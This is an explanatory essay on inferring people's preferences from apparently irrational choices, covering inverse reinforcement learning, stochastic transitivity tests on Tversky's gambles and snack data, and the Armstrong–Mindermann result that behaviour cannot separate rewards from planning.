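# Inferring preferences from people who look irrational: bounded planning, changing motives and nested goals

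## Simple reward models and the behaviour they misread

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often try to infer what people want from what they do. A transport planner records journeys, a shop records purchases, and each uses the records to build a numerical model of people's preferences. The usual method assumes that people choose whatever best serves their preferences, apart from random error. When people do not choose that way, an analyst using this method will infer preferences they do not have. Work on this problem draws on decision theory, economics, cognitive science and inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning.

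Suppose a woman takes a £15 taxi across town every Tuesday. A friend next door would gladly lend her a bicycle, but borrowing it has never occurred to her. She enjoys cycling and would like to save the money, and the taxi is no faster in traffic. An analyst who sees only the trips, and assumes that she picks the best available option, has to conclude that she prefers the taxi. The analyst might infer that she dislikes cycling, values comfort at more than £15, or hates to owe a favour. Any of these would explain the trips, but all of them are false. Someone using that analysis to help her would buy her taxi vouchers, although reminding her about the bicycle would help her more.

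*Bounded Rationality*, a chapter in a course text on decision theory, describes a similar case in which a walker follows the highway because the nicer route through the park does not come to mind. The chapter classes this as a mistake by the walker's own standards, since the park route was available and better suited the walker's beliefs and desires.

### States, actions and rewards

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the framework that economists and AI researchers share. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as the woman being at home in dry weather with £40. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as phoning for a taxi, and each action makes some next states more likely than others. A *reward function* gives each state or action a number for how much the agent wants it. A *policy* gives the probability that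 the agent takes each action in each state. The woman's policy gives phoning for a taxi a probability close to 1.

Many choices bring rewards later as well as now, so the framework adds up rewards over time using a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what will probably follow. Suppose the taxi gives the woman 3 units of comfort at once and nothing afterwards. The effort of cycling counts as −1 unit at once, but the £15 she saves buys a dinner worth 6 units one step later. If γ is 0.9, the bicycle's value is −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4, which is higher than the taxi's 3. If γ is 0.5, the bicycle's value falls to 2, which is lower than the taxi's. An analyst who sees her take the taxi could therefore also wrongly conclude that she is impatient.

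Valuing a sequence of moments by adding up their rewards is an assumption. In *Human Compatible*, a book on how people can keep control of AI, Stuart Russell (2019) says the practice began as a mathematical convenience and was justified later. He compares five moments worth 10 each with five worth 0, 0, 40, 0 and 0. The first sequence has the higher total, 50 to 40, but someone may prefer the second for its one splendid moment, and Russell knows of no mathematical law against that.

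A *simple reward model* assumes, within this framework, that the agent has one fixed reward function and maximises it, either perfectly or with random error. The *planner* is the process that turns a reward function into a policy, including all of that process's limits and biases. A simple reward model assumes a nearly flawless planner, so it must attribute almost everything the agent does to what the agent wants.

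### From choices back to preferences

Economists call their version of the inference revealed preference, and *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) traces it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. If a person could have had either of two things and took one, the economist infers that she preferred it. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell gave the example of a diner who picks ham and cheese pizza over bubblegum and pineapple pizza, and so presumably likes it better. A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944 turns such rankings into numbers. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms, then her choices maximise the expected value of some utility function. One of these axioms is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

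Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the same inference for behaviour that takes many steps. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced it in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Economists have their own method for sequential behaviour, dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust show that its mathematics is much the same as IRL's, although the two fields began separately.

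These models are useful in practice. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone gave little evidence of what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate other rates. The simulations suggested that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. On a larger scale, Google Maps researchers fitted a route-preference model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

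Both projects needed preferences because they had to predict choices in situations nobody had yet observed. If the analyst mistakes an oversight for a preference, that mistake carries over whenever the model is used to predict choices in new situations.

### What the error term can absorb

Nobody chooses perfectly, and analysts allow for that. The most common allowance in machine learning, according to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value times a constant β:

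P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

If two options are worth 2 and 1 and β is 1, the exponentials of their values are about 7.39 and 2.72. The agent therefore picks the better option with probability 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always picking the best option.

Economists derive the same formula from a different assumption. In dynamic discrete choice, the person makes no errors, but her behaviour looks random to the analyst because she acts on things the analyst cannot see, such as a sore knee one morning. The formula cannot be used to tell which account is true, but the difference matters for inferring what she wants. In the machine-learning account, she made a mistake in the 27% of cases where she took the option worth 1, while in the economists' account she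 got what she wanted every time.

The formula fits random slips well, including the tendency for worse slips to be rarer. If the gap between the options widens from 1 to 5, with β still at 1, the worse option's share falls from 27% to under 1%. People do seem to choose more carefully when buying a house than when buying jam.

The formula can misread mistakes that always run in the same direction. With two options and a positive β, it never predicts that the worse one will be chosen more than half the time. Suppose the bicycle is truly worth 2 to the woman and the taxi 1. The formula then predicts a taxi on about 27% of Tuesdays, but she takes one on 19 Tuesdays out of 20. An analyst who keeps β at 1 and looks for the values that make this record most probable will conclude that the taxi is worth more than the bicycle by the logarithm of 19, or about 2.9 units. More Tuesdays like these would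 make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that noise of this kind leaves out the systematic ways in which people depart from the best choice. Their examples include framing effects (where the wording of a choice changes the answer), loss aversion, and misjudging high and low probabilities.

### Limits, motives and nested goals

A rival explanation drops several assumptions of the simple reward model at once. People's reasoning is limited, so they often cannot work out what would be best. They have several motives, which change. They also pursue goals within larger plans, which determine what they consider.

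The idea of bounded rationality goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his works of 1957 and 1979 for the claim that people *satisfice*, meaning that they take an option that is good enough and stop looking. A *bounded agent* is one whose memory, attention, knowledge or computation limits how well it can choose. *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of offering somebody £100 to name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Anyone could say the answer, 181 and 457, if they knew it, but hardly anyone could work it out in time. Revealed preference would wrongly imply that the people who failed did not want the money.

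Russell estimates that a human lifetime involves about twenty trillion motor-control choices. He then imagines a computer a billion trillion trillion times faster than the fastest in existence. In a year, it could list all possible sequences of English words only up to eleven words long.

Russell's main example is Lee Sedol, the former world Go champion, who lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 after playing at least one move that guaranteed his defeat. An observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to infer that he wanted to lose. Russell infers instead that Lee wanted to win but could not compute the right move. Boltzmann noise helps only a little. It makes worse errors rarer, but a losing move is equally bad whether the refutation is two moves ahead or forty. A champion almost never misses a refutation two moves ahead but sometimes misses one forty moves ahead, so no single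 β fits both error rates.

Shortcuts are not always mistakes. *Bounded Rationality* points out that the principle of maximising expected utility concerns which act people should choose and leaves open how they arrive at it. A fielder who keeps the angle to a flying ball within a certain range ends up where it lands, without calculating its trajectory. Habits can work the same way. Showing that someone uses a rule of thumb is therefore not enough to show that the simple reward model fails.

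Modellers use "motives" to mean the separate things an agent wants, and give each its own reward function or a term in a larger one. Russell imagines Alice, who cares about Bob's well-being but also envies him. She values Bob's good fortune because she cares about him, but her envy reduces how much she values it. An observer may find it hard to tell her from a woman who cares only a little and feels no envy, though the two want quite different things.

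Russell also retells an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In one trial, subjects held a hand in water at 14 degrees Celsius for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds at 15 degrees. When asked which trial they would repeat, the great majority chose the longer one, even though it included all the discomfort of the shorter one and more. According to Kahneman, people remember the peak and the end of an experience and mostly neglect its length, so the remembering self and the feeling self have different preferences. Russell notes that Kahneman was unsure whether to call the choice a mistake.

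Russell distinguishes preference *updates* from preference *changes*, which look alike in the data. In an update, a person learns what she already likes. Russell, for example, had never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, and did not know whether he would like it. In a change, the liking itself shifts, as when people who fall seriously ill come to a different view of medical treatment. A model with one fixed reward function can only treat such a shift as error or fit an average that may not describe the person at any time in her life. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks whether a machine should help the person as she is in 2022, as she will be in 2035 or as some average over time.

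People's goals are also nested. In *Human Compatible* Russell describes people as embedded in "a deeply nested hierarchy of 'subroutines'". While he types a sentence he can choose how it continues, but it does not occur to him to stop and take an online rap course, or to burn down the house for the insurance. Some of the options he ignores might be better than what he is doing. On the podcast he called this nesting "the biggest deviation from rationality that humans exhibit", a judgement he drew from everyday examples rather than measurement. In *If We Succeed* he gives a reason to expect the pattern everywhere. He argues that limits on computation *force* people to organise their behaviour hierarchically, because nobody could plan a life one muscle command at a time.

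When goals are nested, a choice is evidence mainly about the alternatives the person compared. Suppose a woman settled long ago on "get a taxi on Tuesdays" and now chooses only between taxi firms. Picking the cheaper firm is good evidence of how she values money, but taking a taxi is very little evidence of how she feels about bicycles, because she never compared the two. Models of hierarchical planning include this by letting an agent choose an *option*, a ready-made course of several actions, as one unit.

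One could also put the commitment into the reward function. *Bounded Rationality* suggests that people attach a negative value to overturning a plan, in which case the woman who sticks to hers is still maximising reward. Both accounts can fit her behaviour on the same Tuesdays, but they differ on whether she would thank a friend for interrupting.

The rival explanation has so many parts that an analyst can use it to excuse almost any choice after the fact, and the woman might just dislike cycling. The analyst therefore first tests whether any single ranking of the options fits the person's choices. Her taxi trips alone would fit one, so the analyst needs choices from varied situations, including a Tuesday on which the friend has just mentioned the bicycle. If no single ranking fits, the analyst chooses a model of why, fits it to the choices and compares it with other models that could have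 produced the same choices. Behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes, so each model also needs assumptions from outside the data. Finally, the analyst decides which of the fitted motives count as what the woman wants.

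## Checking whether choices really break a single ranking

Anyone who ranks her options and always picks the higher one obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of *transitivity*, which says that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Tversky (1969) points out in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that if she can compare every pair in a finite set and her preferences are transitive, an analyst can build a utility scale by giving each option a number so that the preferred one always has the higher number. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) give the usual reason for thinking it irrational to violate transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C. She would then have C again and less money.

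A cycle needs at least three options. Suppose the analyst adds a bus to the taxi and the bicycle and finds that the woman takes the taxi over the bicycle, the bicycle over the bus, and the bus over the taxi. This pattern suggests that no fixed ranking fits her choices, but it could also come from too few observations, a poor description of the options, or pooling choices she made under different preferences.

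### Transitivity when choices vary

People often answer differently when they face the same choice twice, so researchers test transitivity on choice shares, the percentage of times someone picks one option over another. Suppose a person picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires her to pick A over C at least 50% of the time. *Moderate stochastic transitivity* requires more than 70%, the smaller of the two shares, and *strong stochastic transitivity* requires at least 80%, the larger.

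*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) sets out what each version assumes about the person. Strong stochastic transitivity holds if every option has a utility on a single scale and how often the person chooses one option over another depends only on their two utilities. The Boltzmann formula works this way. If A's utility is 1 unit higher than B's, B's is 1 unit higher than C's, and β is 1, the formula gives 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 88% for A over C.

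The weaker versions allow *comparison difficulty* to vary from pair to pair. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two with different operating systems, speeds and storage are hard. Difficulty moves a choice share towards 50% but never past it. If difficulties behave like distances, so that comparing A with C is never harder than comparing A with B and B with C combined, moderate stochastic transitivity still holds. If difficulties can take any values, only weak stochastic transitivity still holds.

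*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the rule that adding an option should not change which of the existing options someone prefers. A woman who picks a taxi over a bus may switch to a scooter if one is offered, but she should not switch to the bus. For choice shares, the rule is that the ratio between two options' shares stays the same whatever else is available. The Boltzmann formula guarantees this because the ratio depends only on the two options' values. But suppose taxis and bicycles each have half the trips, and a second, identical taxi firm opens. The formula gives each of the three options a third of the trips, whereas we would expect the cyclists to keep cycling and the two firms to share the rest. Choices may therefore break this rule only because two options are near-duplicates.

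### Tversky's gambles

Tversky set out to produce cycles. He made five gambles, each of which paid a prize if a spinner landed on black. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a chance of 7/24. Each step from a to e took 25 cents off the prize and added 1/24 to the chance, so gamble e paid $4.00 with a chance of 11/24. On average, e was worth $1.83 and a was worth $1.46. The cards gave the prize as a number but showed the chance only as a black slice of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize, but to choose e over a because the difference in chance was large.

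Tversky tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. One participant picked a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but picked a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One participant, interviewed afterwards, described almost exactly the rule that Tversky had guessed. Asked whether it might make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

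Among 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the gaps between the chances of winning.

### Sampling error

A short record can contain a cycle by chance. Suppose someone is indifferent among three options and picks at random. Leaving ties aside, their choices will favor one option in each of the three pairs. Two of the eight possible combinations are cycles, so a quarter of such records will look intransitive. The rest will look transitive, although no strict ranking produced them. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) warn that random ways of choosing among three options often produce few cycles, so a record with few cycles does not prove that people follow a fixed ranking and occasionally slip.

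Tversky's significance test was faulty. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, report that Iverson and Falmagne rechecked it in 1985. Tversky had compared his results with the standard chi-square distribution, which does not generally apply when the hypothesis is a set of inequalities. With the right distribution, only one person's violation remained significant. Few people noticed the correction, as Regenwetter and colleagues found over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

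They also object to the common practice of counting cycles. If someone flips ten fair coins 20 times each, there may be none that lands heads exactly ten times, and this isn't evidence that the coins are biased, whereas one coin landing heads all 20 times would be strong evidence of bias. Similarly, many slight violations can be weaker evidence against a single ranking than one large violation, so the analyst has to test all the inequalities together.

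### Describing the options

More data will not help if the analyst has described the options wrongly. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen imagines a dinner guest who would like an apple but politely takes nothing because only one is left in the basket. She would have taken one if there had been two. If the analyst records her options as "apple" and "nothing", adding a second apple that she does not take reverses her choice, which breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives. But she cares about the difference between taking an apple and taking the last apple, which the analyst has left out. Once "the last apple" is a separate option, a single ranking fits her choices: an apple when others remain, then nothing, then the last apple.

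This repair can be too easy. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome discusses Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to refuse. Someone could defend Maurice by saying that staying at home after turning down the mountains differs from staying at home after turning down Rome, which would remove the cycle. Broome worries that the same move removes every cycle. If an option becomes a new option whenever the alternative changes, no choice can contradict any other and transitivity rules nothing out.

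Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's defender must then show that it is reasonable to care about avoiding cowardice, which seems possible. It is harder to see why a $5.00 gamble should count as a different option when the card beside it changes. But the rule requires the analyst to judge what it is reasonable to want before finding out what the person wants, and anyone who thinks that reason places no limits on preferences will reject it.

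A more modest check is to test the redescription on new choices. If politeness explains the guest's behaviour, she should take the last apple when she is alone in her own kitchen. A redescription that correctly predicts such choices deserves more trust than one that only removes a cycle from choices already recorded.

### Pooling people who disagree

Few people will repeat the same choices enough times for an analyst to estimate each person's choice shares, so researchers often pool the choices of many people. If three people rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each person is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

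Si finds a less extreme case in an experiment that John Clithero published in 2018, in which 31 people chose between every pair of 17 snacks. KitKat beat M&M's with a share of 0.84, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks with 0.58, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks with 0.61. If everyone shared one utility scale and all pairs were equally easy to compare, KitKat would rank above M&M's and M&M's above Fruit Snacks, so the gap between KitKat and Fruit Snacks would be the widest of the three. KitKat's share over Fruit Snacks would then be at least 0.84, and the Boltzmann formula would put it at 0.88.

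Si shows that a group of people with fixed rankings can produce the same figures, even though an analyst might conclude from them that KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. In this group, 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks; 23% rank Fruit Snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's; 16% rank Fruit Snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat; and 3% rank KitKat first, then Fruit Snacks, then M&M's. The share who prefer KitKat to M&M's is 58 + 23 + 3 = 84%, which matches the original figure, and the other two shares match as well.

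The two explanations lead to different conclusions about what people want. If the comparison is hard, some people who took Fruit Snacks may have made a mistake, but if tastes differ, they got what they liked.

Si's test works out which choice shares a mix of people with consistent preferences can produce. With three options, the analyst adds the shares choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Anyone with a strict ranking must agree with at least one and at most two of these preferences, so the shares for any group of such people add up to between 1 and 2. Letting each person choose with some randomness, on their own utility scale, does not widen this range. The KitKat figures fall within it, at 0.84 + 0.58 + 0.39 = 1.81.

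Now suppose the shares for A over B, B over C and A over C are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. The total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank B above A or C above B. Only 10% make each of those choices, so at most 20% could prefer C to A, but 40% choose C over A. Comparison difficulty can explain these shares if, for example, one person ranks the options A-B-C but finds A and C extremely hard to compare.

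Shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 give the opposite result. Condorcet's three people produce this pattern, but comparison difficulty cannot produce it, because it never pushes a share past 50% and so never turns a ranking into a cycle.

Si applied the test to the snack data and to an experiment by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues (2018), in which people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original. That experiment had 40 originals, 15 distortions of each, and 40 answers for each of 4,800 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of sets of three or five options whose shares each model cannot produce. The last column gives the same percentage for randomly generated shares; the higher it is, the stricter the model.

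| Model | Snacks, sets of 3 | Snacks, sets of 5 | Images, sets of 3 | Images, sets of 5 | Random shares, sets of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared utility scale | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% | over 99.9% |
| One scale, distance-like difficulty | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% | 99.5% |
| One scale, any difficulty | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% | 88.3% |
| Different people, each with their own scale | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 95.2% |

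The mixture fits the real data better than either difficulty model. It is also stricter than the model that allows any difficulty, so its better fit doesn't come from accepting everything. Some of the failures in the first three rows must be sampling error, since a share from 31 people can easily be off by 9 points. To allow for this when testing the mixture, Si measured how far the observed shares fell outside the permitted range, then resampled the data to estimate how often chance would put them that far out. In the image data, Si used half the answers to find sets that broke the mixture model and the other half to test them. The test rejected the model for 1 set of three, 13 sets of four and 66 of the 174,720 sets of five.

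There is also direct evidence that people's tastes in snacks differed. Clithero had asked the same 31 people, ten times per snack, whether they preferred it to a 3 Musketeers bar. 26 of them never changed their answer about Fruit Snacks or about M&M's. Of these, nine preferred Fruit Snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six had the opposite order. Si could not check this for the images because the published data do not identify individuals.

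With five options or fewer, Si's test cannot distinguish a mixture of people from a mixture of people who also find some pairs harder to compare than others, where the difficulty behaves like a distance between the options. The snack choices can therefore be explained without comparison difficulty, but it may still have affected them.

### One person on different occasions

A single person's choices can form the same kind of mixture. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a student, Jim, who lets his supervisor choose where they meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each 20 times out of 30. She teaches next to a different one of the three on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays and always picks the nearest, so her ranking is consistent on any given day.

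The same arithmetic applies as for a group, with occasions in place of people, so the total must again lie between 1 and 2. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed Tversky's eight participants this way, six fell outside the range, but only one significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices, a second set with equal average payoffs, and a third with prizes such as film rentals. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in each set, with other gambles in between so that earlier answers were harder to remember. Of the 54 resulting records, two broke the limits significantly, slightly fewer than the 2.7 expected by chance at the 5% level. Both came from the same student, though, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that student. The test was not especially weak, since in simulations it caught an average of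 77% of randomly chosen violations.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that there is little evidence of intransitivity but argues that this test can miss it. For example, someone might go through all three pairs 100 times, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A on 66 rounds and the reverse on the other 34. Every round is intransitive, yet the three shares (0.66 each) add up to 1.98, which passes the test. The test misses the cycles because it averages each pair separately, which loses the record of which choices were made in the same round.

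That record matters for one of Regenwetter's students. In 12 of 20 rounds, the student preferred each gamble in a set of four to the next, yet preferred the last to the first. Birnbaum calculates that if each choice were independent of the others, a mixture of transitive rankings would produce that many such rounds less than 1% of the time. He adds that the result may still be luck, because the five gambles contained five different sets of four in which the pattern could have appeared.

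Birnbaum also doubts the test's assumption that a person's choices are independent draws from an unchanging set of rankings. For 15 of the 18 students, choices in rounds further apart in time were less alike, as one would expect if their preferences drifted during the experiment. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) object that the independence tests Birnbaum later developed have unknown false-alarm rates and give results that do not replicate within the same participant.

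Birnbaum prefers to show people each pair twice in a round and treat reversals as errors. If someone reverses 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%, because 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. He reports that he and Gutierrez used this method in 2007 on gambles like Tversky's and estimated that about 1% of people had truly intransitive preferences among three of the gambles. By contrast, Ranyard and Taylor's *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences* describes six replications of Tversky's task in which a model based on comparing the gambles one feature at a time fitted most people well. Many of those people predictably broke weak stochastic transitivity. But Jim's supervisor breaks it too, so that finding alone does not rule out a mixture of consistent rankings.

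The mixture explanation therefore works for one person as well as for many, provided that her rankings come up independently and with stable frequencies. Choice shares alone aren't enough to tell whether they do, or whether she acts on one motive at a time or weighs several in every choice. Recording when and where each choice took place helps. Once Jim knows which building his supervisor teaches in each day, he no longer needs three rankings to explain her choices, because she always prefers the shorter walk.

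## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

If a person's choices still break every single ranking after these checks, the analyst has to explain how someone with her wants came to choose as she did. There are two unknowns, what she wants and how she turns wants into actions, and her choices are evidence about the two together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write this as

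p(R) = π

where R is her reward function, p is her planner and π is her policy. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if together they produce it.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the analyst already knows what the person would do in every state and what each action leads to. Even then, many pairs of a reward function and a planning method would fit the person's behaviour, and more observation would not rule any of them out.

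### Three explanations of a taxi ride

Suppose the woman chooses between a taxi and a bicycle and always takes the taxi. At least three pairs produce this policy:

| Planner | Reward for taxi | Reward for bicycle | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Taxi |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Taxi |
| Takes the taxi out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Taxi |

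A friend who believed the maximiser explanation would pay for her taxis, while one who believed the minimiser explanation would try to keep her out of them, because she would be reliably choosing what she least wants. If she has only a habit and no wants, neither friend can help her. The minimiser explanation sounds absurd only because of what we already believe about people. The explanation from the start, that she would prefer the bicycle but never thinks of it, is a fourth pair compatible with her behaviour.

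The same trick works for any policy. The analyst gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, and concludes that the person maximises reward. It even works for the cycle of taxi, bicycle and bus, since the analyst can treat each pair of options as a separate state and reward whatever the person picks there. Broome worried about this kind of unlimited redescription.

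### Any reward function fits

In their first theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy. Knowing everything a person would do therefore doesn't rule out any reward function. They call this a *no-free-lunch* result, after machine learning theorems showing that no method does well on every possible problem without assumptions about the problem.

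Bayesian statistics does not avoid the difficulty. To calculate how probable a policy is under a given reward function, the analyst needs a probability for each planner, and the policy alone does not determine those probabilities.

Someone who wants to help the person has no safe strategy either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm by *regret*, the value lost by not acting optimally under the true reward function. They apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the regret at least half its maximum possible value. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the helper always books a taxi. If the woman values the taxi at −1 and the bicycle at 1, she loses 2, the maximum. The helper can reduce the worst average loss to 1 by tossing a coin to choose between them, but no strategy can guarantee a smaller one.

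### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem when they fit a curve, since infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and they usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether preferring simplicity would also lead an analyst to the right planner and reward function. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, called its *Kolmogorov complexity*.

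They first show that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy, because any program that outputs the pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to output the policy. But a short instruction also turns the policy into the habit explanation ("follow this policy and set every reward to zero"), and similarly short instructions produce the maximiser and the minimiser. All three are therefore at most a few instructions more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

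Whether a pair takes only a few instructions to describe depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true pair and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove the result only for "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign take short programs.

They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function barely changes the length of the program. Even if an analyst found the right pair by looking for a simple one, a pair that assigns the person exactly opposite wants would be almost as simple. Either could be the shorter of the two, so always choosing the shorter one could select the wrong pair. A program that minimises a number is equally simple whether that number measures what the person wants or what she is trying to avoid.

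Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but have not proved, that the pair people would consider reasonable is much more complex than the three in the table. One of their arguments is that people's biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes has to imply how large such errors are in every situation. The three pairs in the table contain no such detail, since the person either never errs or always makes the worst choice. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and change their minds when they hear arguments, so any particular division into wants and mistakes seems to contain information that the behaviour does not. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to make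 the division and have not found one.

These arguments are weaker than the proofs. They show that the right pair is complex, but the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the policy. A person's policy is also very complex, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by representing her wants and her limitations. Then the details of her biases could add little complexity, and choosing the simplest explanation would lead to something close to the right one. Nobody has shown whether this is so, but the result about reversed signs holds either way.

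Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function still allows the habit explanation, whose rewards are all zero, and limiting only the complexity of the planner still allows the maximiser and the minimiser. An analyst could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a mixture would meet this requirement, such as a planner that follows habit in half the states and maximises reward in the rest. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the habit explanation, because following a habit takes no longer than running the policy.

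### What remains ambiguous when the planner is known

IRL researchers had long known about a milder ambiguity. Even if the analyst knows exactly how the person plans, several reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

Some explanations of the same behaviour differ only in scale. In the Boltzmann formula, the choice shares depend only on β times each option's value. If two options are worth 2 and 1 and β is 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time. The share is the same if both values are doubled and β is halved, so the analyst cannot tell someone with strong wants who chooses carelessly from someone with weak wants who chooses carefully. This doesn't matter if the analyst needs only one person's ranking of the options, which stays the same, but it does if the analyst has to decide which of two people wants the last taxi more.

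*Reward shaping* changes more than the scale. The analyst picks any number h for each state and replaces each reward with

new reward = old reward + γ × expected h of the next state − h of the current state

In the earlier example, γ was 0.9, the taxi brought 3 units at once, and cycling brought −1, followed by a £15 dinner worth 6. If h is 5 for the state in which she has the £15 and 0 for every other state, the reward for cycling becomes −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5, and the reward for the dinner becomes 6 − 5 = 1. The value of cycling is still 3.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.4, and the taxi is still worth 3.

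Under the original rewards, she dislikes cycling and loves the dinner, while under the new ones she enjoys cycling and cares fairly little about the dinner. No record of her choices in this environment could show which is true. But suppose the friend starts charging £15 to lend the bicycle, so that cycling no longer pays for dinner. Under the original rewards, she would then take the taxi, which has a reward of 3 against −1 for cycling. Under the new ones, she would cycle, for a reward of 3.5 against 3 for the taxi.

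An extreme version uses the logarithm of the policy as the reward function. If the woman takes the taxi 95% of the time, the taxi gets a reward of log 0.95, or −0.05, and the bicycle gets log 0.05, or −3.00. With β at 1, these rewards reproduce her choices, and the same method works for anyone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that every reward function producing the same policy differs from this one only by shaping.

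### Conditions for recovering rewards

Rawat and Rust explain the problem by counting. Suppose there are ten states, each with three actions. The analyst needs 30 rewards, but the choice shares in each state must add up to 100%, so the policy gives only 20 independent numbers. One number per state is missing, which is why the analyst could choose h freely.

Economists usually fill the gap by assuming that they know the person's discount factor and that she correctly judges what each action is likely to lead to. They then add a restriction on the rewards. One is to assume a formula with only a few unknowns, such as the weights a traveller puts on time, cost and comfort. Another is to assume the reward for one action, called the *anchor action*, in each state. The analyst can then calculate all the other rewards from how often people choose each action. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people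 reading serial fiction in which the researchers set the reward for quitting at zero.

The anchor needs a justification, because a wrong one does not show up in the data. Rawat and Rust warn that the model will still fit the observed choices perfectly, but its rewards and its predictions for new situations may be wrong. The choice of anchor matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the woman likes cycling, although, as *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) points out, it makes no difference to someone who only wants a reward function that reproduces the policy.

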